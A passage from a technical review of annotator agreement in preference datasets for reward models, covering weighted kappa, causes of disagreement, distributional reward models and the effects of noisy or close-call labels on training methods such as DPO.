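The HelpSteer3-Preference paper lists its agreement figure of 0.890 alongside 0.878 for HelpSteer2-Preference, but only the older figure excludes pairs that average 0. With those pairs included, the HelpSteer2-Preference figure is 0.843. That is the closer comparison, so the improvement was probably larger than the difference in the paper's table. The filters still differ, because HelpSteer3-Preference dropped the whole pair if any annotator called both responses invalid, while HelpSteer2-Preference dropped only that annotator's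 answer.

Filtering raised the agreement figure for HelpSteer2-Preference from 0.489 to 0.843, even before the researchers removed pairs whose ratings averaged 0. Readers therefore can't infer from HelpSteer3's figure of 0.890 how often two of its annotators agreed before filtering.

### High weighted kappa with unreliable close calls

Quadratic weighting also makes these figures look better than the labels on close calls. Weighted kappa can be written as

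$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared difference between two annotators on the same pair}}{\text{average squared difference expected by chance}}$$

When two annotators slightly prefer opposite responses, the penalty is small, as it is on Anthropic's eight-point scale. On a scale from −3 to +3, ratings of "slightly A" (−1) and "slightly B" (+1) have a squared difference of 4, out of a maximum of 36. Ratings of +1 and +3 receive the same penalty, even though both annotators prefer B.

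The penalty can be even smaller because the scale has no zero. Software that numbers the six options in order, as the scikit-learn library does, treats −1 and +1 as one step apart rather than two. A disagreement between them then counts for 1/25 of the maximum penalty instead of 1/9.

Weighted kappa can be high even when annotators often disagree about the winner, as an invented dataset shows. Half the pairs are obvious, and both annotators give them the same score, −3 or +3 equally often. On the other half, each annotator guesses either −1 or +1 at random. They disagree on a quarter of all pairs, with a squared difference of 4 each time, so the average squared difference is 1. If their answers were matched at random, the average would be 10. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 1/10 = 0.90, about the same as the published figure for HelpSteer3-Preference. Yet the annotators choose the same winner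 only 75% of the time, and ordinary kappa for the winner is 0.50.

HelpSteer2-Preference is a less extreme real example. Before the last filter, the kept annotators disagreed about the winner on 22% of pairs, almost always two against one. Two of them chosen at random would therefore have picked the same winner about 85% of the time, which gives an unweighted kappa of about 0.71, compared with a weighted kappa of 0.843 at that stage.

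Weighted kappa also depends on how widely the answers spread over the scale. In HelpSteer3-Preference, it was 0.896 for general prompts and 0.857 for multilingual ones, even though annotators were about as close to each other on both. If kappa's denominator is estimated from the published standard deviations, the average squared difference between two annotators was about 0.87 for general prompts and 0.83 for multilingual ones. Kappa was lower for the multilingual prompts because preferences on them clustered near zero, while preferences on the general prompts clustered near "better" in either direction.

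Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendor for the general prompts may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgments. Training annotators to exaggerate could raise weighted kappa without making them any better at choosing the winner.

### Agreement among domain experts

Experts might agree more because they notice errors that other annotators miss. For *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked people in 44 occupations to compare language models' work with that of an experienced professional. The work included legal documents, spreadsheets and slide presentations. Graders didn't know who had produced each piece, and they spent more than an hour on each comparison on average.

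Two graders agreed 70.8% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 65.7% of the time. As in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, a comparison earned half credit when one grader called a tie and the other picked a winner, so guessing would score at least 50%. In the invented example with equal and clear pairs, annotators agreed 57% of the time with ties as a third answer. Half credit would raise that figure to 74%.

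Applying the same rule to the MT-Bench counts gives agreement among the graduate students of about 75% on the first question and 77% on the follow-up, slightly higher than among the professionals. This doesn't show that students judge better, because the professionals had to assess hours of work, often with several files, and some of the models they judged were nearly as good as the human experts. MT-Bench included models that usually lost by a wide margin.

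Experts also agreed more often when grading less capable models, whose work Patwardhan and colleagues say is easier to tell apart from a professional's. This fits the pattern of lower agreement on close calls, but one-sided results would raise agreement even if the comparisons were no easier. GPT-4o's work beat the professional's only 12.5% of the time. If two graders each preferred the professional 87.5% of the time, regardless of the task, they would agree on 78% of tasks by chance. For GPT-5, which won 39% of the time, chance agreement would be 52%.

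The researchers consider Cohen's kappa less suitable because a tie lies between the two possible wins. But weighted kappa is meant for ordered answers like these and would have corrected for chance.

A separate check gives a better idea of how often experts reversed each other's choices. The researchers took tasks on which a grader had preferred the professional's work to GPT-5's and asked other experts how serious the model's failure was. In 23% of ratings, the new expert thought GPT-5's work was better. The most common rating was that it was acceptable but weaker than the professional's. The true reversal rate could be higher if knowing the first verdict made some experts reluctant to overturn it.

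In HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators needed a relevant degree to judge science and mathematics responses, and software engineering experience to judge code. Weighted kappa was 0.894 for science and mathematics and 0.897 for code, almost identical to the 0.896 for general prompts. The specialists may have needed their training to reach the same agreement on harder material. The filters also removed the largest disagreements from every subset, which could have hidden a difference between them.

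### What researchers need to disclose

An agreement figure depends on who is being compared. *HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports 67.0% agreement among people who compared model responses, but this figure compares each annotator with the most common answer of three others. If errors are independent, as assumed earlier, it corresponds to only about 62% agreement between two individuals.

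Readers also need to know the tie rate and what annotators were told about ties. The HREF annotators could declare a tie only when they couldn't tell which response was better, and they did so 4.9% of the time. On the first MT-Bench question, the tie rate was about 21%, even though people had been told to choose ties sparingly. Removing ties would therefore change the HREF agreement figure much less than the MT-Bench one.

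Researchers who filter their data should report agreement before the first filter and after each one, along with the share of labels and pairs removed. They could also ask new annotators to judge a random sample of the finished dataset. Because the filters did not select these annotators for agreeing with the existing labels, their choices would show how well the labels predict another person's choice.

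The most useful summary of annotator agreement is a table that counts every combination of answers from two annotators, such as one choosing "A slightly better" and the other "B slightly better". Readers can use it to calculate agreement with or without ties, apply any weighting, and see how often annotators chose opposite winners on close calls. A single average is not enough to judge agreement on close calls, even if researchers describe exactly how they calculated it.

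Publishing each annotator's individual answers is better still, because it also lets other researchers undo the filtering. NVIDIA originally released only combined HelpSteer2 ratings. With help from the dataset's creators, Zhang and colleagues later published the individual ratings, including those the filters had removed.

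## Error or difference of taste: the MultiPref and HelpSteer2 disagreements

Zhang and colleagues used individual labels from HelpSteer2 and a second dataset, MultiPref, to examine which pairs annotators disagreed about and why. They concluded that most disagreements came from differences in what people wanted rather than mistakes. If they are right, many disputed pairs aren't close calls, because two annotators can each see a clear winner but choose different responses.

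### Strong preferences in opposite directions

MultiPref contains 10,461 pairs of responses. Two crowdworkers and two people with a graduate degree in the relevant field judged each pair, according to *ResponseRank* (2025). They could call a tie or mark one response as clearly or slightly better. Their weighted kappa was only 0.268.

Such a low figure could arise because the responses were nearly equal, so Zhang and colleagues looked for "diverging preferences", pairs on which annotators disagreed about the winner and at least one of them had a strong preference. These made up about 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. For HelpSteer2, the researchers counted a one-point difference between an annotator's two ratings as a slight preference and a larger difference as a strong one.

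Low agreement alone therefore can't identify a close call. Suppose two annotators slightly prefer A and two slightly prefer B, while on another response pair two strongly prefer A and two strongly prefer B. In both cases, only two of the six possible pairings of annotators agree on the winner. A developer who discarded response pairs with low agreement would lose both, although only the first looks like a close call.

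The 39% and 24% figures still include some close calls, since a single strong preference is enough for a pair to count. One annotator may strongly prefer A while the other three slightly prefer B. Requiring strong preferences in both directions lowers the shares to 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2.

The repeated judgments in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* showed that even a strong preference may not be stable. Suppose two responses are equally good, but each annotator reports a strong preference 20% of the time, split evenly between the two. With four annotators, about 10% of such pairs would show strong preferences in both directions by chance.

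### Ten causes of disagreement

To find out why preferences diverged, Zhang and colleagues read 100 randomly chosen diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes. Three of the researchers then labeled 50 new pairs from each dataset to test whether they could apply the list consistently. A pair could have more than one cause.

| Group | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
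| Style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| | Format | 20% | 32% |
| | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| | One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| | Both refuse, but differently | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False claims or broken output | 14% | 24% |

Verbosity was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. For example, when someone asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one response took 356 words and the other 53. Annotators also disagreed about format, as when two explanations of regional Chinese hot pots differed in their use of numbered lists and headings.

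An underspecified prompt allows more than one reasonable reading. When one user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server, one response described itself as a reliable server, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. In an example of an error, a user asked for an algorithm to find a generator of a mathematical group, and one response recommended the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers. An annotator would need some number theory to notice the mistake.

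The researchers agreed moderately well on the causes of disagreement. When two sets of causes had to match exactly, kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. With partial credit for overlapping sets, Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure, was 0.68 and 0.62. The frequencies are rough because they come from at most 150 pairs per dataset, so the 38% figure for verbosity has a margin of error of at least about 8 percentage points.

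### How much of the disagreement was error?

Zhang and colleagues write that factors such as verbosity, complexity and underspecified prompts influenced more than 75% of disagreements, and conclude that most reflect individual tastes rather than annotators' errors. But a factor can influence a disagreement without fully explaining it. The percentages in each column of the table add up to about 160%, so the average pair had about 1.6 causes, and one pair could involve both a difference in style and an error.

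The error category covers mistakes in the responses, not mistakes by annotators. An annotator may overlook a false claim, which is a mistake, or notice it and consider it unimportant, which is not. The taxonomy also has no category for misreading a prompt or clicking the wrong button. The true rate of annotator error could therefore be lower or higher than the 14–24% in the table.

Almost any two responses differ in length or layout, including pairs on which annotators agree. If verbosity were just as common among those pairs, it would be a poor explanation of the disagreement. The researchers could have checked this by applying the same list to a mix of agreed and disputed pairs without knowing which were which. They also inferred the causes by reading the examples, so the annotators might have given different reasons.

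Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) did ask annotators for reasons in *VariErr NLI*, but on a different task. Four annotators decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each label. At least a month later, they judged whether each explanation made sense, including their own, without seeing who had written it. On 37.6% of the 500 items, at least one annotator rejected one of their own explanations.

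Removing labels that annotators no longer supported raised agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) from 0.35 to 0.50. Legitimate variation remained, with an average of 1.5 labels per item. About 15% of the distinct labels counted as errors, meaning that everyone who had chosen the label rejected their own explanation for it.

We can't estimate MultiPref's error rate from these results, because Weber-Genzel and colleagues chose items on which earlier annotators had disagreed, and reading other people's explanations may have changed some annotators' minds. But the results do show that annotators can identify many of their own mistakes, even on items with more than one valid answer. Zhang and colleagues give good evidence that differences of taste are common, but they don't show how common they are compared with mistakes.

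### How reward models treat divided opinion

Whatever the cause of a divided vote, a reward model should not treat the majority's choice as a clear winner. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on each dataset and tested them on 500 held-out pairs. One of the models learned to predict HelpSteer2's combined ratings, and these were its average score gaps:

| Held-out pairs | Average gap between the two scores |
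|---|---|
| Annotators agreed on a winner | 1.57 |
| Most annotators saw a tie | 0.86 |
| Diverging preferences | 1.22 |
| Strong preferences in both directions | 1.34 |

The researchers describe the gaps on diverging pairs as similar to those on agreed pairs, but for this model, the average gap on diverging pairs was about halfway between those for ties and agreed winners. More worryingly, the gap was larger on the most sharply divided pairs. A chat model trained on these scores would learn to favor one side even where people strongly disagreed.

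A language model acting as a judge had the same problem. On MultiPref, it named a winner about as often when annotators disagreed (74% of pairs) as when they agreed on a winner (73%). It did so less often when they agreed on a tie (43%).

This can distort benchmark results. WildBench, for example, uses a language model as its judge. Zhang and colleagues examined the 50 WildBench prompts they predicted would be most divisive. In 21 of them, one model complied with a request that another refused, and the judge preferred the complying response every time. Responses that asked the user to clarify an ambiguous request lost in five of six cases.

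### Distributional reward models

Zhang and colleagues' solution is a reward model that predicts a range of opinions about each response instead of a single score. In one version, the reward for a response follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The difference between two rewards then has the distribution

$$r_A-r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\mu_A-\mu_B,\; \sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\sigma_A\sigma_B\right)$$

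where $\rho$ is the correlation between annotators' opinions of the two responses. This has the same form as Thurstone's law, except that the spread now represents variation among people. During training, the researchers set a higher $\rho$ for pairs that more annotators had called ties.

The model counts a difference between −0.5 and 0.5 as a tie, a difference of 0.5 to 1.5 in either direction as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong one. Training adjusts the model so that these probabilities match the annotators' answers. Two pairs can then have the same average gap but very different predictions, as in this calculation for responses that are equal on average:

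| Standard deviation of the difference | Tie | Slight preference, either way | Strong preference, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 68% | 31% | Under 1% |
| 2 | 20% | 35% | 45% |

In the first row, the two responses are nearly equal in quality, while in the second, people disagree about which is better. An ordinary reward model would give both responses in each pair the same score.

The researchers tested how well the models could identify pairs on which annotators strongly preferred opposite responses. They used AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen pair of this kind as more divisive than a randomly chosen pair on which annotators agreed. Guessing gives 0.5. On MultiPref, the mean-and-spread model scored 0.615, while an ordinary Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels scored 0.458. Both models predicted individual preferences with about 66% accuracy.

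For HelpSteer2, the best detector predicted the probability of each of the five possible ratings for a response. Its AUROC was 0.648, compared with 0.482 for the Bradley–Terry model, but it was about two points less accurate at predicting preferences. The gain was about 0.16 on both datasets.

That comparison exaggerates the improvement. For ordinary reward models, it used a small reward gap as the sign of disagreement, but scores below 0.5 mean that divided pairs tended to have larger gaps. Reversing the rule would have raised the Bradley–Terry scores to 0.542 and 0.518 and reduced the gains to about 0.07 and 0.13. Even the best model would rank a divided pair and an agreed pair in the wrong order about 35% of the time. It also can't distinguish lasting differences in taste from careless answers, because both make annotators' labels vary.

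### Answers without a settled preference

A distributional model still treats every label as someone's preference, which Ghafouri and colleagues dispute. They distinguish non-attitudes, answers from people with no real opinion, from constructed preferences, which people form from whatever seems important when they are asked. The idea of non-attitudes goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to the same survey questions on several political issues were only weakly correlated over time.

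Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, while constructed preferences call for better questions and cautious interpretation. Methods that preserve diverse opinions are appropriate only for real preferences.

The researchers propose four checks for stability: repeating an item later, rewording it without changing its meaning, reversing the order of the responses, and comparing the annotator's answers to related questions. None of these detects annotators who each have a consistent but different interpretation of a word such as "helpful", so the researchers also recommend interviews and comparisons between groups.

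To test the effect of rewording, the researchers used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a 100-point scale. The researchers judged three pairs of prompts to be equivalent, and on those pairs 16.7% of annotators' ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request to override a nuclear reactor's controls 100 and a reworded version 0. But the first version's average rating was also 15 points higher, so other annotators may have seen a real difference in meaning.

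Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, but their appendix suggests a smaller effect. In simulated votes by five annotators, 17 prompts changed when only the more consistent half voted and 11 changed when only the less consistent half did. Added together, these would be 18.7% of a 150-prompt dataset, so the 18.6% may combine them. If so, keeping only the more consistent annotators changed about 11% of verdicts.

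The measure of inconsistency is also questionable. It compares how much each annotator's ratings vary within a topic, such as self-harm, with how much they vary within random groups of that person's ratings. Someone who rates every prompt on a topic as extremely harmful will look consistent, while someone who separates mild requests from dangerous ones may look inconsistent. This could help explain why the more consistent annotators rated harm 13 points higher on average. According to the paper, it is still unknown whether filtering by inconsistency improves a reward model.

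Their evidence comes from individual ratings, and they accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. Non-attitudes are more plausible when two responses are close in quality and an annotator may see no difference worth reporting. Non-attitudes are also an alternative explanation for some of Zhang and colleagues' divided pairs, since two people without a settled view about length may still choose opposite responses.

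### Separating ties, slips and lasting differences

The most direct way to tell these explanations apart is to ask the same person again and then ask more people. Suppose everyone must choose A or B:

| What is happening | One person changes their choice when asked again | Two people choose opposite responses | A's share of votes as more people judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| True tie, and everyone guesses | 50% | 50% | Near 50% |
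| A is better, and each person is right 85% of the time | 26% | 26% | Near 85% |
| Half the people prefer A and half prefer B, each choosing their favorite 95% of the time | 10% | 50% | Near 50% |

Having the same annotators repeat the comparison distinguishes a lasting difference in taste from a true tie, though both split the vote evenly. Adding more annotators then distinguishes a tie from occasional mistakes, because mistakes still leave a clear majority.

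*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves a general version of this result. If $p$ is the chance that a particular person chooses A, it can be written as

$$D_{\text{different}}-D_{\text{same}} = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p)$$

Here $D_{\text{different}}$ is how often two different people choose opposite responses, $D_{\text{same}}$ is how often one person chooses opposite responses when asked twice, and $\mathrm{Var}(p)$ is the variance of $p$ across people. If everyone has the same chance of choosing A, $D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}}$ is zero, however noisy their choices are. In the last row of the table, it is about 40 percentage points. The test requires one person's two answers to be independent given that person's preference. If people remember and repeat their first answer, the test will overestimate lasting differences between people.

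The formula applies roughly to Dsouza and Kovatchev's experiment, in which students contradicted each other 19% of the time and themselves 12% of the time. The seven-point difference suggests that more than a third of the disagreement between students was lasting. The true share may be higher, since switching from ratings to comparisons probably caused some of the self-contradictions. The formula also doesn't account for the students' option to report no preference.

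The choice of additional annotators matters because recruiting only one kind could hide a difference between groups and give the appearance of consensus. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that MultiPref's crowdworkers and experts disagreed substantially on individual pairs, although their judgments produced the same ranking of six models. With ten models, disagreement of that size would change the ranking 86% of the time.

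Asking for reasons can show whether a disagreement comes from an unclear prompt, a missed error or a different priority, but people's explanations aren't always reliable. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), researchers secretly swapped annotators' chosen and rejected responses, then asked them to justify their choices. Thirty-nine of the 50 annotators reported none of their four swaps, and some gave reasons that fit the response they had rejected. It is therefore safer to collect reasons along with the first choice and later ask annotators whether they still stand by them, as Weber-Genzel and colleagues did.

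*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that annotators who went back and forth between two responses at least twice, which may be a sign of indecision, disagreed more often, but rereading was more common among annotators who agreed. Agreement was not significantly related to whether annotators gave the same reason for their choice.

Basic repeat testing is cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 project. They suggest 15–20 repeats per person, but even 20 leave a margin of error of about 20 percentage points for someone who is 70% consistent. A single repeat is weak evidence about a particular pair, because an annotator who is guessing will make the same choice half the time. Repeats are more informative when pooled across a group of pairs, such as all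 those graded "slightly better".

Developers can then record true ties as ties and use a majority vote to correct slips. When people have lasting differences in taste, a majority label hides the minority's preference, so developers can keep the share of votes for each response or write instructions that specify which preference the model should follow.

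## What unreliable close calls do to a trained model

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a label on an evenly matched pair carries more information about the score gap than a label on a pair with a clear winner. This seems to be a reason to keep labels on close calls, even if annotators' choices on them are partly guesses. Experiments have had mixed results on whether discarding these labels helps, partly because they test different kinds of closeness and noise.

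### Why a close call can be informative

Fisher information measures how precisely one observation pins down an unknown quantity. If A leads B by a score gap $d$, an annotator picks A with probability $p=\sigma(d)$, and the Fisher information about $d$ in one label is

$$I(d)=\frac{\sigma'(d)^2}{p(1-p)}=p(1-p)$$

The information one label gives about the quality gap between A and B is the squared slope of the logistic curve divided by the variance of the label. The slope and the variance both equal $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that A wins, so the information does too. It is 0.25 at a tie and 0.09 when A wins 90% of the time, so one label at a tie gives almost as much information as three labels at 90%. Near a tie, A's win rate is more sensitive to the gap. Raising the gap from 0 to 0.5 moves the win rate from 50% to 62%, while raising it from 3 to 3.5 moves the win rate only from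 95% to 97%.

Even when the size of the gap between two responses is known, identifying the better one can take many labels. If the gap is 0.1, a majority vote needs about 1,100 independent labels to pick the better response 95% of the time. Three labels are enough if annotators are right 90% of the time.

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, calculate how many labels it takes to estimate A's share of the votes to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The answer is 97 labels for a tie and 35 when A wins 90% of the time. This doesn't contradict the Fisher calculation, because a 10-point margin covers only gaps from −0.4 to 0.4 around 50%, but every gap above 1.4 around 90%.

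### From one gap to a reward model

A reward model doesn't estimate each gap separately. It learns how much various qualities matter and applies that to new responses. Suppose two responses differ by $x$ points in a single quality, and the score gap is $wx$, where $w$ is the weight the model must learn. The information about $w$ in one label is $x^2p(1-p)$. If the true weight is 1, the figures are:

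| Difference $x$ | Chance of picking the better response | Information about the gap | Information about the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 0.28 |

A pair with no difference in quality teaches the model nothing about the weight, and the most useful pair has a fairly clear winner.

Close calls can be more informative when they involve a real trade-off. Suppose A leads by 3 points in accuracy and B leads by 3 points in conciseness, with equal true weights. The pair is a tie, but each label carries $3^2\times 0.25=2.25$ units of information about the difference between the two weights, about five times the highest figure in the table. So the theory supports keeping these close calls, but gives little reason to keep those in which the responses are nearly the same.

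Annotators' errors may not be random. If annotators add half a point for length, the longer of two equally good responses wins 62% of the time, and collecting more labels only reinforces the model's mistaken preference for the longer one. With a quality gap of 3 points, the better response still wins at least 92% of the time despite the same bias.

With one label per pair, a model has to average over many pairs to learn that two responses are nearly equal. The usual loss for each pair keeps falling as the preferred response's lead grows, even if annotators would have split evenly. A model that relies on general qualities can't fit contradictory labels, so its scores end up as a compromise, but one that memorizes individual pairs can give a wide lead to a response that was preferred by chance.

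### Flipping labels on purpose

Researchers can measure the harm from wrong labels by corrupting a known share of labels they treat as correct. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) did this for Reddit summaries and Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues. They trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model on human comparisons and treated its scores as the truth. They then used a 770-million-parameter language model to generate eight responses to each prompt and grouped the responses into four pairs. They corrupted 5% to 50% of the resulting labels, ran DPO, and counted how often the reward model scored the trained model's answers above the original model's.

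They corrupted labels in three ways:

- **Random flips**, in which every label has the same chance of being wrong.
- **Bradley–Terry errors**, which are most common when the scores are close.
- **Noisy scores**, in which random error added to each response's score sometimes reverses the order. These errors also cluster in close pairs.

When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, raising that share by 10 percentage points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model still beat the original more than half the time with 45% of labels wrong, but less than half the time when the labels were random.

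A rough calculation helps explain the steep drop. If a share $\varepsilon$ of labels is flipped at random, the average signal shrinks to $1-2\varepsilon$ times its original size, and a developer needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels to estimate it equally well. That is about 1.6 times as many at 10% noise, 6 times at 30% and 100 times at 45%.

At the same overall error rate, the three kinds of noise did similar harm. This is surprising, because choosing the worse response in a close pair should reduce quality only slightly. One possible reason is that a narrow loss lowers win rate as much as a large one.

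The kind of noise did affect which remedies worked. The researchers removed pairs when the reward model's scores implied a confidence in the winner below a set threshold. A threshold of 80% removed over half the pairs but consistently improved results for both kinds of score-dependent noise. It didn't help with random flips, because clear pairs were just as likely to be flipped. A threshold of 99% hurt performance in every case by leaving too little data. Strengthening DPO's penalty for moving away from the original model didn't generally help.

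The filter used the same reward model that defined the correct labels and evaluated the results, an advantage real developers don't have. Gao, Alon and Metzler may also overstate how noisy real data are. They put the noise in MT-Bench's human labels at 19–37%, which matches how often two people disagreed. If errors are independent, 19% disagreement implies that only about 11% of labels are wrong.

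### Training on different levels of agreement

Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied real disagreement between human annotators. They took pairs from OpenAI's summary comparisons that more than one annotator had judged and built four training sets of 2,000 pairs each: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one with a balanced range, and one random sample. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 other pairs.

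The low-agreement set produced clearly the least accurate model, and the balanced set produced the most accurate. The researchers then compared each model's scores with expert ratings of news summaries, using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. These are the results for the most accurate version of each model:

| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
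|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Balanced range | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Gooding and Mansoor conclude that training on pairs with a range of agreement levels works better than training only on high-agreement pairs. The evidence for this mix is much weaker than the evidence that training only on low-agreement pairs is harmful. Averaged over the four qualities, the balanced and high-agreement models both score 0.57, while the model trained on a random sample scores 0.63. The balanced model did well on coherence and relevance but was far worse than the high-agreement model at recognizing factual consistency.

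The low-agreement set is also an extreme case. One example is a pair of summaries with 11 votes each, so any single label for it is arbitrary. An ordinary "slightly better" label may be more reliable, and OpenAI had found that low-confidence labels still improved its reward model.

When the researchers used the reward models to train a small summarizer, the balanced set again gave the best results and the low-agreement set gave the worst. They scored the summaries with ROUGE, which counts words and phrases shared with a reference summary, so the scores aren't a reliable test of whether people would prefer the new summaries.

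### Keeping only the widest gaps

Lin and colleagues select pairs by what they call Preference Difference. They train an initial reward model on all the data and calculate $|s_A-s_B|$, the distance between its scores for the two responses. They then train again on the pairs with the largest distances.

The experiments used between 40% and 90% of the pairs in Anthropic's data and compared the results with those from random subsets. After the models were trained with reinforcement learning or DPO, GPT-4 judged their answers against the preferred responses in the test set.

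| Model and training method | All pairs | Best random subset | Best subset by score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B, reinforcement learning | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% |
| Llama 2 7B, reinforcement learning | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% |
| Mistral 7B, reinforcement learning | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% |
| Llama 2 7B, DPO | 66.8% | 62.2% | 73.6% |

The best selected subsets contained 40–60% of the data. Each subset figure is the best result from several sizes, which favors subsets over the full data. A random 60% of the pairs also beat the full data by 4.5 points on Mistral, which suggests that results vary considerably between runs. Still, selecting by score gap beat random selection by at least 6 points every time.

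The theoretical argument for the method is weaker. Lin and colleagues compare the loss from one label with the loss from the true split of votes. When the label matches the likelier winner, the squared error for a pair is $(1-p)^2s^2$, where $p$ is that response's probability of winning and $s$ is the model's score gap. They conclude that the average error is lower when $p$ is high and similar across pairs. But their derivation averages $(1-p)^2$ and $s^2$ separately, as if they were unrelated, even though $p=\sigma(s)$ in their model. The error is zero when the scores are equal, because the loss is 0.69 whichever response wins, and it peaks at a gap of about 1.3.

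The argument works better for a model that has memorized its labels. If the model has a gap of 3, the squared error is 2.25 when people would split evenly, but only 0.02 when 95% of people prefer the winner.

Filtering barely changed the reward models' accuracy on test pairs, so accuracy doesn't explain the improvement in the final models. Training on clearer pairs did increase the reward models' average confidence in their choices, which means it widened the gap between the scores they gave the two responses. Wider gaps may have strengthened the push toward high-scoring answers during reinforcement learning.

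The measure also doesn't account for whether the score gap agrees with the label. If the initial model gives a much higher score to the response that the annotator rejected, the pair still counts as a good one to keep.

### Difficult pairs in DPO

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, argue that difficult pairs can harm a model even when the labels are right. They split the data in half, trained models on each half, and measured the DPO loss on the other half. They did this three times and averaged each pair's losses. Their method, Selective DPO, keeps the pairs with the lowest losses.

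Most of their tests used UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 response pairs rated by language models. Using the easiest half of the data, they raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 15.1% to 27.1% for Mistral 7B and from 18.2% to 24.9% for Llama 3 8B. In this benchmark, a language model compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, and the win rate is corrected for the judge's preference for longer answers.

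To check whether wrong labels explained the harm, the researchers reversed the labels on the most difficult 40% of pairs in a smaller dataset. This didn't help, so they concluded that label noise wasn't the main cause. But reversing labels helps only if more than half of them are wrong, and if the labels on difficult pairs are close to random, the reversed labels are too.

The better evidence comes from models of different sizes. The best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one. Larger models may be able to learn distinctions that only confuse smaller ones. However, difficulty here is measured by loss, so it covers more than close calls. A pair with equal scores has a loss of 0.69, and the loss is higher when the model scores the rejected response well above the preferred one. The most difficult pairs therefore include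 some where the model's scores clearly contradict the label.

In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue for using close pairs differently. They trained separate DPO models on 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs from each of three difficulty levels, and performance fell as the rating gap narrowed. Their explanation involves a side effect of DPO's loss, which depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Training can therefore reduce the probability of both responses, as long as it reduces that of the rejected one more. The risk is greater when the responses share much of their text.

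MixDPO first runs DPO on clear pairs, then uses SFT to train the model to imitate the preferred responses from the 7,387 closest pairs. A wrong label does less damage in SFT because the model benefits about as much from imitating either of two equally good answers. If both answers are poor, however, the model learns from a poor example.

The two studies get conflicting results for Selective DPO on Llama 3 8B:

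| Method | Gao, Li and colleagues, length-controlled win rate | Pang and colleagues, length-controlled win rate | Pang and colleagues, ordinary win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | 18.2% | 9.4% | 16.8% |
| Selective DPO | 24.9% | 8.9% | 30.4% |
| MixDPO | Not tested | 14.4% | 36.7% |

In the second study, Selective DPO nearly doubled the ordinary win rate, but correcting for length eliminated the gain. Gao, Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method favors longer responses.

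MixDPO scored lower than ordinary DPO on another benchmark, Arena-Hard (16.6% compared with 20.4%). Its performance also depends heavily on the cutoff. When the researchers used SFT for about half the pairs instead of the closest tenth or so, the length-controlled win rate fell to 3.8%, well below ordinary DPO. A few close pairs may be useful as examples to imitate, but the result doesn't support using SFT for all moderately close pairs.

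### Changing the loss

Developers can also keep close calls and change how the model learns from them. The simplest option is label smoothing, which Eric Mitchell proposed for DPO in 2023. It assumes that each label is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$:

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(s_w-s_l)-\varepsilon\log\sigma(s_l-s_w)$$

For a single pair, this loss is lowest when $\sigma(s_w-s_l)=1-\varepsilon$. With an error rate of 10%, the optimal score gap is therefore about 2.2 instead of unlimited. The method treats disagreement as labeling mistakes that are equally common on every pair, so it limits the gap for clear preferences as much as for doubtful ones.

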